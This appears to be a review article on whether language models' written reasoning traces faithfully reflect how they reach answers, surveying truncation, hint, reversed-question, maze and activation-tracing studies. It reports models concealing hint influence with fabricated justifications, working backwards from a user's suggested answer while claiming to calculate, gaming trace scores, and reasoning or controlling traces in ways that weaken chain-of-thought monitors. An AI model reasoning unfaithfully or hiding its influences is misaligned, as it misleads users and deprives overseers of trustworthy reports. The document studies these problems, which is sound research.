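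Cutting the trace short is also only a valid test if it stops the model's reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, found that models sometimes keep reasoning in the answer section after someone inserts the marker that ends the trace. *OS-Pruner* (2026) describes the same behaviour after very early cuts. An unchanged answer would then look independent of the trace, even though the model had done the missing reasoning in the answer section.

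Experimenters can prevent this by writing the beginning of the final answer themselves, so that the model has to fill in the result immediately. But the model may then give an invalid answer. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) examines whether models take "some" to mean "some but not all". The researchers had to drop 1,163 traces from one model, Qwen3.5-9B, because it gave an invalid answer for at least one of the points where they cut the trace short. Another model, EXAONE-Deep, chose the "not all" reading 61.5% of the time after 128 tokens and 17.9% of the time by the end of the trace, so its answers changed as it reasoned.

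### Scores for dependence and sufficiency

Yu and colleagues turned the cutting test into a score called causal importance. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to its own final answer after the question and the first $k$ tokens of the trace, and let $p_T$ be the probability after all $T$ tokens. The score is

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \operatorname{JS}(p_k, p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are:

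$$\operatorname{JS}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2}, \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

It is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 bit when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose the probability of the final answer is 0.1 for the first three quarters of the trace and 0.9 afterwards. The average of 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.5, and $H(0.5) = 1$, while $H(0.1)$ and $H(0.9)$ are both 0.469. Each token in the first three quarters therefore contributes 0.531 bits and each later token contributes 0, so the score is $0.75 \times 0.531 \approx 0.40$ bits. If the probability is 0.9 from the start, the score is 0.

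The score also depends on when the jump happens. If the same jump comes after the first quarter of the trace and the model spends the rest checking its answer, the score is only 0.13 bits, although the model needed that first quarter just as much. A low score can therefore mean that the model ignored its trace, or that it reached its answer early and kept writing.

Yu and colleagues measure sufficiency by deleting the stated answer from the trace and giving the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The trace scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. A low average shows that the traces are too vague to follow on their own, but a high average is less informative because the standard is lenient.

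### Forty tasks with answer rewards

Yu and colleagues used these scores to see how RLVR affects a model's reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles that programs can generate and mark. The tasks included small sudokus, geometry problems and instructions for rearranging a grid of numbers.

Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Rewarding answers sometimes weakened the link between trace and answer, and a developer couldn't count on it to strengthen the link.

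Some traces became almost empty. For futoshiki, a number puzzle with inequality signs between the cells, the model wrote only that the player needs to solve the puzzle and find the right numbers. Another small model, Llama 3.2 3B, ended up copying the phrase "reasoning process here" from the instructions.

The researchers then trained the same model to answer without writing a trace. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, it did slightly better without one, by 5.3 percentage points on average. On tasks where either score was high, the model that wrote traces was 18 points more accurate. This comparison is the best evidence in the study because it doesn't depend on when the model settled on its answer. If the low scores had come from useful reasoning followed by long checks, removing the traces should have lowered accuracy.

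### Two remedies

One remedy is a small amount of imitation training before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to generate worked reasoning traces for eight tasks on which both scores had been close to zero. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to imitate these traces, without their final answers, and then applied RLVR as before.

| Worked traces imitated first | Causal importance after RLVR | Sufficiency after RLVR |
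|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18–0.28 | about 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the worked traces and reached roughly 50–63% with the larger sets of traces. The model could apparently already use written reasoning on these puzzles, but rewarding only its answers had not led it to do so.

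The other remedy adds the causal importance score or the sufficiency score to the reward for a correct answer, and it needs no worked traces. Rewarding either score generally raised both, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers also tried a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained.

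Neither score measures whether the steps are valid, and some of the traces are nonsense. One task is to find the minimum number of swaps that would make a string of ones and zeros alternate. A model rewarded for causal importance filled two lists with numbers such as 992, 210 and 689 and gave 557 as the answer. A model rewarded for sufficiency calculated that each of two patterns needed ten swaps, then concluded that the minimum was −1.

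Rewarding causal importance may also make a model worse at new tasks. In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-4B on two kinds of puzzle and tested it on five others. It solved 37.0% of the new puzzles before training, 41.8% after training that rewarded answers alone, and 34.2% after training that also rewarded causal importance. They argue that cutting a trace removes information as well as reasoning, so this reward can encourage traces that are less informative and contain less exploration and self-correction.

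*CRoS* uses its own test, which keeps every line of the trace but shuffles the order. If the original answer becomes less likely, the order of the argument mattered. With a score from this test as part of the reward, the model solved 46.8% of the new puzzles. But shuffling misses some dependence. A trace that lists three separate facts makes sense in any order, so it would get a low score even if the model used all three. The score also doesn't directly measure what the trained model depends on, because the shuffled traces are run through a frozen copy of the untrained model.

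### Harder problems and larger models

The 40-task study doesn't settle what happens when a model can't learn to answer without reasoning first. When Yu and colleagues trained on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, causal importance rose from 0.23 to 0.51, sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. Sufficiency also generally rose in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the puzzles. The declines may therefore be partly due to small models and puzzles with shortcuts. The study also limited traces to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many reasoning models write.

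Even on the MATH problems, higher scores did not guarantee sound steps. In the example the researchers print, the model had to find the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3 - |x|$. This region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. After training, the model described it as a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). Using a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, it calculated the area as 4.5. The shape is wrong, but a reader could still recover the correct answer from this trace, and the model may well have relied on it.

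Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning traces from three larger models after every sentence. They kept only traces in which the reasoning had clearly helped, so their results don't show how often a trace has no effect on the answer. The probability of the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, well before the end. Gemma 4 typically reached this point after 13–23% of its tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

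These early jumps can give a trace a low causal importance score even when the model needed the trace to reach its answer. A Gemma 4 trace that went from 0.1 to 0.9 at that point would score between 0.07 and 0.12 bits, so Yu and colleagues would have put it in their low group.

Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to problems from the 2025 AIME competition.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, alterations before the jump | Answer unchanged, alterations after the jump |
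|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the early reasoning stayed intact when the researchers altered the later part. It still shows that the model depended much more on the steps before the jump. Scalena and colleagues call the later steps "epiphenomenal", meaning they have little or no effect on the answer. That term seems too strong for the last row, where altering the later steps changed 28% of the answers.

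Later steps may also be useful even when they don't change the answer, since a check that finds no mistake leaves the answer as it was. In *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026), removing the last segment of each trace saved 26.8% of the tokens and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. If checking corrected one answer in 500, removing it would lower accuracy by the same 0.2 percentage points. Checking that rarely changes an answer may be a poor use of computing power, but the small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the checking was fake.

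### Planting a hint

Cutting a trace can't reveal an influence that isn't written in it. To look for such influences, experimenters ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. They keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option and check whether the hint appears in the new trace. The hint probably affected the answer in these cases, so a trace that leaves it out is at least incomplete.

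Anthropic published results from this test in April 2025. When a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. For more worrying prompts, which told the model it had gained unauthorised access to the system and then gave it the answer, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that omitted the hints were longer on average, so the models weren't leaving them out to save space.

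Models trained to reason still seem to do better than others. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that three reasoning models described such cues much more reliably than the non-reasoning models they tested. But more training on answers may not help for long. When Anthropic trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard maths and coding problems, the model mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another.

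In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do this on more than 99% of prompts, but in most settings their written reasoning disclosed it less than 2% of the time. It often gave made-up arguments for the wrong answer instead. In one example, the question is which of four things increases cancer risk, a hint points to fish, and the model writes a long explanation of why fish is correct. Such a trace leaves out the hint's influence and also gives false reasons for the answer.

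Anthropic lists several limits. Exam questions don't normally contain hints, and these questions were easy enough for the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. On a harder task, a model might have to write down what it relied on.

### Influence through steps that don't name the hint

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint is different from misreporting the reasoning. They argue that a trace will always omit some influences because it is a short account of a very large computation. A hint can also shape the steps a model writes without being mentioned in them.

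They tested this by swapping traces. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the trace the model writes for it, and let $x_h$ be the question with the hint and $c_h$ the trace the model writes for that. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted option, then

$$\text{direct effect} = p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c).$$

The direct effect is the change in the hinted option's probability when the hint is added and the old trace is kept, and the indirect effect is the change when the new trace is pasted in without the hint. Suppose the model gives the hinted option a probability of 0.1 with the old trace and no hint, 0.5 with the old trace and the hint, and 0.4 with the new trace and no hint. The direct effect is then 0.4 and the indirect effect is 0.3, so the new trace can raise the probability of the hinted option even without the hint.

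With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three main models on all three sets of questions, even though the traces didn't mention the professor. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger varied by model and hint. When the hint was metadata that contained the answer, the direct effect was usually larger.

They also replaced whole traces with three dots. For traces that had failed the hint test, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time in many settings, and up to 60% of the time for one small model. In those cases, the answer depended on a trace that the hint test had counted as unfaithful.

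Zaman and Srivastava's argument from repeated sampling is weaker. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B had about a 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. They take the rise with more attempts as a sign that single traces are incomplete. But if each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 attempts would produce at least one mention 89% of the time, and a user who read one trace would still usually miss the hint. For the other two kinds of hint, extra attempts barely raised the small models' chance of a mention, which they see as evidence that the measure can distinguish incomplete traces from unfaithful ones. But if the chance per trace were very low, the chance over 16 attempts would stay low under either explanation. At 0.2% per trace, 16 attempts would produce a mention only 3% of the time.

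The language model that judged whether traces mentioned a hint was also unreliable. It detected only 31% of the real mentions, and only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their tests using only traces that contained no words from the hint, and reached the same conclusions.

Their reply shows that failing a hint test doesn't prove that a model ignored its trace, but leaving the hint out can still mislead readers. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write arguments for option C, and those arguments then lead it to answer C, the answer depends on the trace. On a causal account of basing, the arguments might be among the model's reasons for the answer. But someone reading the trace would think the arguments came from the question alone, and wouldn't know to ask whether the professor was right.

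### Asking the reverse question

A model can also have a bias that nobody planted. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) look for such biases by asking a model a question and its reverse in separate conversations, such as whether place A is south of place B and whether B is south of A. If one of the places is south of the other, a model that answers "no" to both questions must be wrong once.

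When asked whether the Ajay River is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. It correctly reasoned that the river is in India, in the northern hemisphere, and the salt flat is in Argentina, in the southern hemisphere. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it should have said "yes" for the same reason, but it answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. This time it argued that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents. Either argument might look acceptable alone, but together they show that the model wasn't consistently following the rule it gave for the first question.

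Arcuschin and colleagues built 4,834 pairs of questions about places, people, books and films, and collected ten responses to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions, which together exclude most random mistakes. Accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points, the model had to favour "yes" or "no" across the whole group of similar questions, and its errors had to match that bias.

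| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pretrained only | 3.25% | GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
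| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no thinking | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

Reasoning before answering reduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate, but a longer reasoning limit did slightly worse than a short one. The model more often declined to answer for lack of information under the short limit, while under the long one it sometimes invented reasons for a "yes" or a "no".

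These rates are consistent with Claude's much higher failure rate of 75% on planted hints. The hint test counts only cases in which a hint changed the answer, whereas this test counts every pair of questions, including those where the model had no bias to report.

An unfaithful pair could also come from honest reasoning about different facts. Changing the order of the names might lead a model to recall a different release date for the same film, for example, and then reason from that date. In the median model, only the facts changed in 52% of unfaithful pairs, so this could explain many of them, but it can't explain the 18% in which only the argument changed.

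Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a model assumes that the book with the more serious-sounding title is longer, then makes up page counts to match. It would answer both versions of the question consistently and pass.

### Illogical shortcuts in hard mathematics

Arcuschin and colleagues also searched solutions to Putnam competition problems for cases where a model reaches the correct answer but makes a clearly illogical step, presents it as sound and never admits the gap.

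In one problem, the model had to find every positive whole number $n$ for which positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $2a^n + 3b^n = 4c^n$. Only $n = 1$ works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried a single set of numbers for $n = 2$, which failed, and then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards, though the trace contains no such examination. It also swapped two numbers in its example for $n = 1$, writing $b = 3$ and $c = 2$ when a correct solution is $a = 3$, $b = 2$, $c = 3$.

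To find such cases, the researchers started with 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions that reached the correct answer. A language model picked out the steps the written argument relied on and answered eight yes-or-no questions about each one. The researchers then read every solution it flagged. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 could often recognise their own bad steps when asked about them in a new conversation.

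Reasoning models took fewer of these shortcuts than ordinary models from the same three developers. The shortcuts also tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers generated new solutions to problems where a shortcut had already appeared, 65% contained one, compared with 18.8% overall.

A flagged solution has an invalid step and misdescribes the work behind it. But the researchers chose the important steps by reading the argument. They didn't change those steps to see whether the answer changed, so the method doesn't show whether the answer depended on them. Claude might have guessed $n = 1$ from the start or inferred it from the one failed attempt.

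### Models of late 2026

Most of the hint and reversed-question results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and newer models may be harder to test by reading their traces. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over their written reasoning and described this as reassuring, since it makes a trace harder to manipulate. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported that by October, GPT-6 Astra could change its written reasoning on request far more often than earlier OpenAI models. If a model can choose what its trace contains, an experimenter learns less from a trace that mentions no hint.

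Reading the trace can make oversight worse. Exame reports that in a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6.2 Astra missed more violations by GPT-6 Astra when it could read the full reasoning than when it saw only the actions. OpenAI didn't explain why, and other studies have found that reading traces helps.

This problem affects the reversed-question test less because the test begins with contradictory answers, which an experimenter can detect without trusting the trace. Cutting a trace doesn't rely on the model's honesty either, but it requires access to the trace. Arcuschin and colleagues left out OpenAI's reasoning models because the company doesn't publish their traces.

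### What each test detects and misses

| Test | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace and force an answer | Text that the model needed to reach its answer | Redundant reasons, checks that found no mistake, and influences that the trace leaves out |
| Alter a step | Steps whose content affects the answer | Steps that the model silently corrects or can do without |
| Shuffle the steps | Dependence on the order of the argument | Dependence on facts that work in any order |
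| Give the trace to another reader without the question | Traces too vague to lead to an answer | Invalid steps, and reasoning that the model wrote but didn't use |
| Plant a hint and look for it in the trace | Failure to report a known influence | Influences that nobody planted, and hints that act through the written steps |
| Paste the hinted trace under the original question | Influence that passes through the written steps | Whether a reader could tell that the hint shaped those steps |
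| Ask the reverse question | Arguments that change to protect a biased answer | Biases that give consistent answers to both versions |
| Look for illogical steps in correct solutions | Gaps that the model presents as sound reasoning | Whether the answer depended on the bad step |

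## Comparing the written reasoning with the computation behind it

Altering a model's written reasoning shows whether the text affects the answer, but not what the network was computing as it generated that text. To study that computation, researchers have trained small models on problems where a program can check every written step, and have traced the activations inside a larger model.

### Mazes in which a program can check every step

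Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes. Each maze is a 30-by-30 grid of cells that are either free or walls. The model reads the positions of the start, goal and walls, then must give a path from start to goal that doesn't cross a wall. The path doesn't have to be the shortest.

The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an "open" list of cells it has found but not yet explored, and a "closed" list of cells it has finished with. It gives each cell $n$ a score,

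$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the number of moves from the start and $h(n)$ is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. A cell five moves from the start, three columns and four rows from the goal, scores $5 + 7 = 12$. The algorithm closes the open cell with the lowest score, adds its free neighbours to the open list, and repeats until it closes the goal. Each time it opens or closes a cell, it prints a line with the cell's coordinates and the two numbers.

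Each line of a model's trace has an exact meaning, so a program can replay the trace and reject it at the first illegal operation, such as exploring a wall or closing a cell that was never open. The program also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

The models used the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture with a vocabulary of only 944 tokens, which reduced them to about 380 million parameters. They started from random parameters and had never seen human language. Some trained on 500,000 mazes made by Wilson's algorithm, which produces corridors without loops. Others trained on 500,000 mazes with walls placed at random over 30% to 50% of the grid.

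The researchers then shuffled the traces to make a second version of each training set. Each maze kept its correct path, but its trace now recorded a search through another maze with a different start and goal. They tested all the models on five kinds of maze, using 1,000 new mazes of each kind. Wilson, Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, while caves have open chambers.

| Test mazes | Wilson training, no traces | Wilson training, correct traces | Wilson training, swapped traces | Scattered-wall training, correct traces | Scattered-wall training, swapped traces |
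|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Kruskal | 6.9% | 83.2% | 85.0% | 44.6% | 51.0% |
| Depth-first | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% | 19.9% | 29.0% |
| Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% | 62.1% | 95.4% |
| Scattered walls | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 56.2% | 89.1% |

Models trained on swapped traces did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and often better, although none of the traces they wrote were valid. Models trained on paths alone did far worse.

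Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes found a right path after an invalid trace. The Wilson model's traces were valid for about 97% of the Wilson mazes it solved, and the scattered-wall model's traces were valid for 81% of the scattered-wall mazes it solved. In 8% of the Wilson model's responses across all five tests, the trace obeyed every rule of A*, but the model then gave a different path from the one it had worked out.

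Longer problems had more invalid traces. In a separate experiment, the share of right answers with a valid trace fell from 88% at the lengths used in training to 52% at the greatest length tested. The standard is strict because one wrong line invalidates the whole trace. A trace of 4,250 tokens has about 850 lines, so if errors were independent, a model that got 99.92% of its lines right would produce a valid trace only about half the time. The models had learned most of the procedure but could not carry it out reliably over hundreds of steps.

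### The same models after reinforcement learning

Valmeekam and colleagues next trained the models with GRPO on 10,000 more mazes. They did the same with models that had learned from a mixture of correct and swapped traces for a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. The table shows each model's results on new mazes of the kind it had trained on.

| Training mazes and traces | Right answers before | Right answers after | Valid traces among right answers, before | Valid traces among right answers, after |
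|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct | 79.9% | 89.6% | 97.1% | 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped | 83.3% | 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Scattered walls, correct | 56.2% | 89.1% | 81.1% | 43.4% |
| Scattered walls, swapped | 89.1% | 98.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Wilson, half swapped | 61.8% | 87.9% | 81.2% | 73.6% |
| Wilson, three-quarters swapped | 60.0% | 91.2% | 30.3% | 13.2% |

After reinforcement learning, the scattered-wall model trained on correct traces got many more answers right. But the share of all mazes for which it gave a right answer with a valid trace fell from about 46% ($0.562 \times 0.811$) to about 39%.

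The two models trained on mixtures could write either kind of trace, and in both, the share of right answers that came with valid traces fell as accuracy rose. Wen and colleagues assume that valid reasoning succeeds more often than invalid reasoning. That assumption may not hold here, since models can learn to solve these mazes at least as well while writing traces about a different maze.

### The case against reading traces as thought

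Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the text a model writes before its answer can improve the answer without meaning what it appears to mean. Several of them develop the argument in *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026). They accept that this text helps models and that some of it may make sense to a reader, but they object to relying on its apparent meaning. Models learn from human writing, so they may write "aha" or "wait a minute" because people do, whether or not anything corresponding has happened inside the network.

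They suggest thinking of a trace as an addition to the prompt. A useful trace $z$ for a question $x$ is one that satisfies

$$P(\text{right answer} \mid x, z) > P(\text{right answer} \mid x),$$

and nothing in this condition requires $z$ to be readable, let alone valid. For comparison, they point to the meaningless strings of characters that can make a model ignore its safety training. Such a string changes what the model does without giving it a reason.

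Kambhampati and colleagues also worry about how traces affect readers. They report an experiment in which people who couldn't check a model's answers trusted them more when shown the trace or a summary of it, whether or not the answers were right. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend checking the solution itself and giving no weight to how sensible the trace looks.

The conclusion seems right for the models trained on swapped traces. A record of a search through another maze contains no information about where the walls are in this one, so the model must have computed the path from the question in its activations. Training on the irrelevant traces may have helped by teaching it how cells connect in any grid. Writing thousands of tokens also lets a network do more computation before it answers, regardless of their content.

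The experiment doesn't show that the models trained on correct traces ignored them. If one pupil can do a sum in her head, that doesn't mean another ignores his written working. To test whether the models used their traces, the researchers would have had to change a coordinate or a cost in a correct trace and see whether the path changed too.

### Models that already know human language

The researchers ran a smaller version of the experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base, a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters. They rewrote the A* records as English sentences and trained the model on 50,000 Wilson mazes.

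| Test mazes | Before training | Paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 1.3% | 99.7% | 100.0% | 98.0% |
| Kruskal | 1.5% | 98.5% | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Depth-first | 1.3% | 78.2% | 99.3% | 76.6% |
| Caves | 14.5% | 61.5% | 53.4% | 38.1% |
| Scattered walls | 0.2% | 0.2% | 6.0% | 0.7% |

Valmeekam and colleagues call these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, because training on swapped traces raised accuracy far above that of the original model. But training on paths alone also raised it far above that level, and gave higher accuracy than training on swapped traces on four of the five kinds of maze. The most surprising finding from the small models, that irrelevant traces work as well as correct ones, did not hold here. Training on correct traces gave higher accuracy than training on swapped ones on every test, by 23 points on depth-first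 mazes. On the three kinds of maze without loops, whenever the model trained on correct traces answered correctly, its trace was also fully valid.

The researchers point out that Qwen3's pretraining data may have included maze problems, so the model may only have needed to learn the answer format. That would explain why paths alone were enough on familiar mazes, but not why correct traces helped so much on depth-first mazes.

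Kambhampati and colleagues report other evidence from pretrained models. In one study, Llama and Qwen models answered questions better after imitating incorrect intermediate steps than after imitating correct ones. In another, a small model improved greatly by imitating solutions whose arithmetic was mostly wrong. So training text can be useful even when it's invalid, including for a model that understands English.

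This finding is about what a model can learn from, so it doesn't settle whether a trained model uses what it writes. Scalena and colleagues tested that more directly by altering early numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions, which often changed its answers. The content of the text mattered in those cases, which is hard to explain if traces work only as filler.

### Traces as imperfect evidence

Researchers who want to keep reading traces mostly defend a weaker claim than the one Kambhampati and colleagues attack. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) proposes reading traces for signs that a model intends to misbehave. It accepts that this will miss some misbehaviour and recommends using it alongside other safety methods. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the traces of reasoning models can be far more effective than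 monitoring their actions and outputs alone.

Successful monitoring of reasoning traces for misbehaviour is evidence that some of the text is connected to the model's behaviour, since unconnected text wouldn't help anyone predict it. It isn't evidence that the steps are valid or that the answer is based on them. A monitor looking for misbehaviour needs much less from a trace than a reader looking for grounds. A trace that includes "I'll change the test so that it passes" is a useful warning even if every other line is nonsense.

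The design of language models gives another reason to expect traces to matter on hard problems. A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, produces each token by passing activations through a fixed number of layers. Later tokens can use intermediate results from earlier ones, but only in higher layers, so a long enough chain of dependent steps runs out of layers. Writing a result down avoids this limit because the written token enters at the first layer. To solve a problem that needs more consecutive steps than its layers can perform, a model must use the text in some way, though the text could still carry the results in a form that people misread.

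The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Korbak and colleagues warn that the usefulness of traces may be fragile and depend on how developers train their models. Kambhampati and colleagues see that fragility as a reason not to rely on traces for safety at all.

### Tracing activations

In March 2025, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced the computation Claude 3.5 Haiku used to produce particular tokens.

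The researchers found individual neurons hard to interpret, so they trained a replacement for part of the network. It uses about 30 million "features", of which only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas or numbers ending in 6. For a given prompt, the researchers ran the original model and added a separate error term for whatever the replacement got wrong, so that the two matched exactly. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next token. They cut the resulting large graph down to its most influential parts and grouped these by hand.

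Such a graph is a hypothesis about the original model, because the replacement model might reach the same output in a different way. The researchers tested it by changing activations in the original. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed features for Texas leading to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas activations with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This kind of test comes closer to McCain's condition for basing than altering a trace does, because it changes an unwritten intermediate result and leaves the text unchanged.

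#### Adding 36 and 59

The researchers asked the model for 36 + 59, and it answered 95 without writing any steps. They found two main paths running in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit, using features that respond when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. A later stage combined the two results.

This method is sound as long as the estimate is good enough. Any ten consecutive whole numbers contain exactly one that ends in 5, so if the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97 and the second path gives a last digit of 5, the sum must be 95.

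When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That explanation is a valid argument for 95 that anyone can check, but it isn't how the model found the answer. The model probably learned to add by being trained to predict sums, and learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match its method.

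A step-by-step grader would give this explanation full marks, but the model wrote it only after answering. If it had written out the carrying first, the written digits could have affected the answer, and the researchers would have had to trace that computation separately.

#### Working backwards from a suggested answer

In another test, the model had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by five and round down. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4, and asked the model to check. The model wrote that the cosine is 0.8 and five times 0.8 is 4, so the answer is 4.

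The graph showed that the 0.8 came from the user's suggested answer, 4. The model had found the number that would give 4 when later multiplied by five. Interventions on the activations supported this. The model had worked backwards from the suggested answer to the cosine, although its written steps present the answer as calculated from the cosine.

The true cosine is about 0.76 if 23,423 is in radians and about 0.92 if it is in degrees, so 0.8 is wrong either way. Multiplying by 5 and rounding down gives 3 in radians but 4 in degrees, so a grader whose answer key used degrees would give this response full marks.

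When the researchers gave the model the square root of 0.64 in place of the cosine, the graph showed it computing the root, as its written steps said. The model had written much the same kind of text for the cosine with a suggested answer, but that account was not faithful. When they asked for the cosine without suggesting an answer, they found no sign of the calculation the model claimed to have done. That finding is weaker than the other two, because the method can miss a calculation that took place.

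#### How much the tracing recovers

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes. Even on short, simple prompts, the graphs captured only a fraction of the model's computation. Some of the rest is in the error terms, which nobody can interpret. The method also takes as given which earlier tokens the model attends to, without explaining why.

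It took a person a few hours to understand a single graph, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. Reasoning traces can run to thousands of tokens, each with its own graph, so nobody could audit a whole trace by hand this way. The study shows that written reasoning can differ from the actual reasoning, but a handful of successful graphs aren't enough to estimate how often this happens.

### Reasoning without written steps

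The addition example involves a small calculation, but newer models can do far more without writing anything down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) studies how well models reason when they write no steps and how far they can control what their traces contain. Both abilities could make traces less useful to a monitor. According to Inc. Russia, the work covers OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

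OpenAI found that models are better at reasoning without written steps when their underlying pretrained model predicts text better, and that some architecture changes also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI's researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models become more intelligent. Inc. Russia adds that in some trials, models with more control over their written reasoning were no better at evading a monitor.

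Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is the loss for a reference text divided by the number of tokens, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, a drop from 0.819 to 0.76 raises the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next token from 44% to 47%.

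It makes sense that better prediction would go with more unwritten reasoning, because human authors leave out most of their working. For example, a model predicting the number after "it follows that $x =$" has to do the missing algebra before it writes the next token. Pretraining rewards the model for doing this algebra but not for showing how it did it.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that the two are strongly correlated across models and asks every leading laboratory to publish both. A correlation of this kind doesn't prove that better prediction is the cause. Developers improve many things between one model and the next, a point that thezvi makes about perplexity and mathematical ability.

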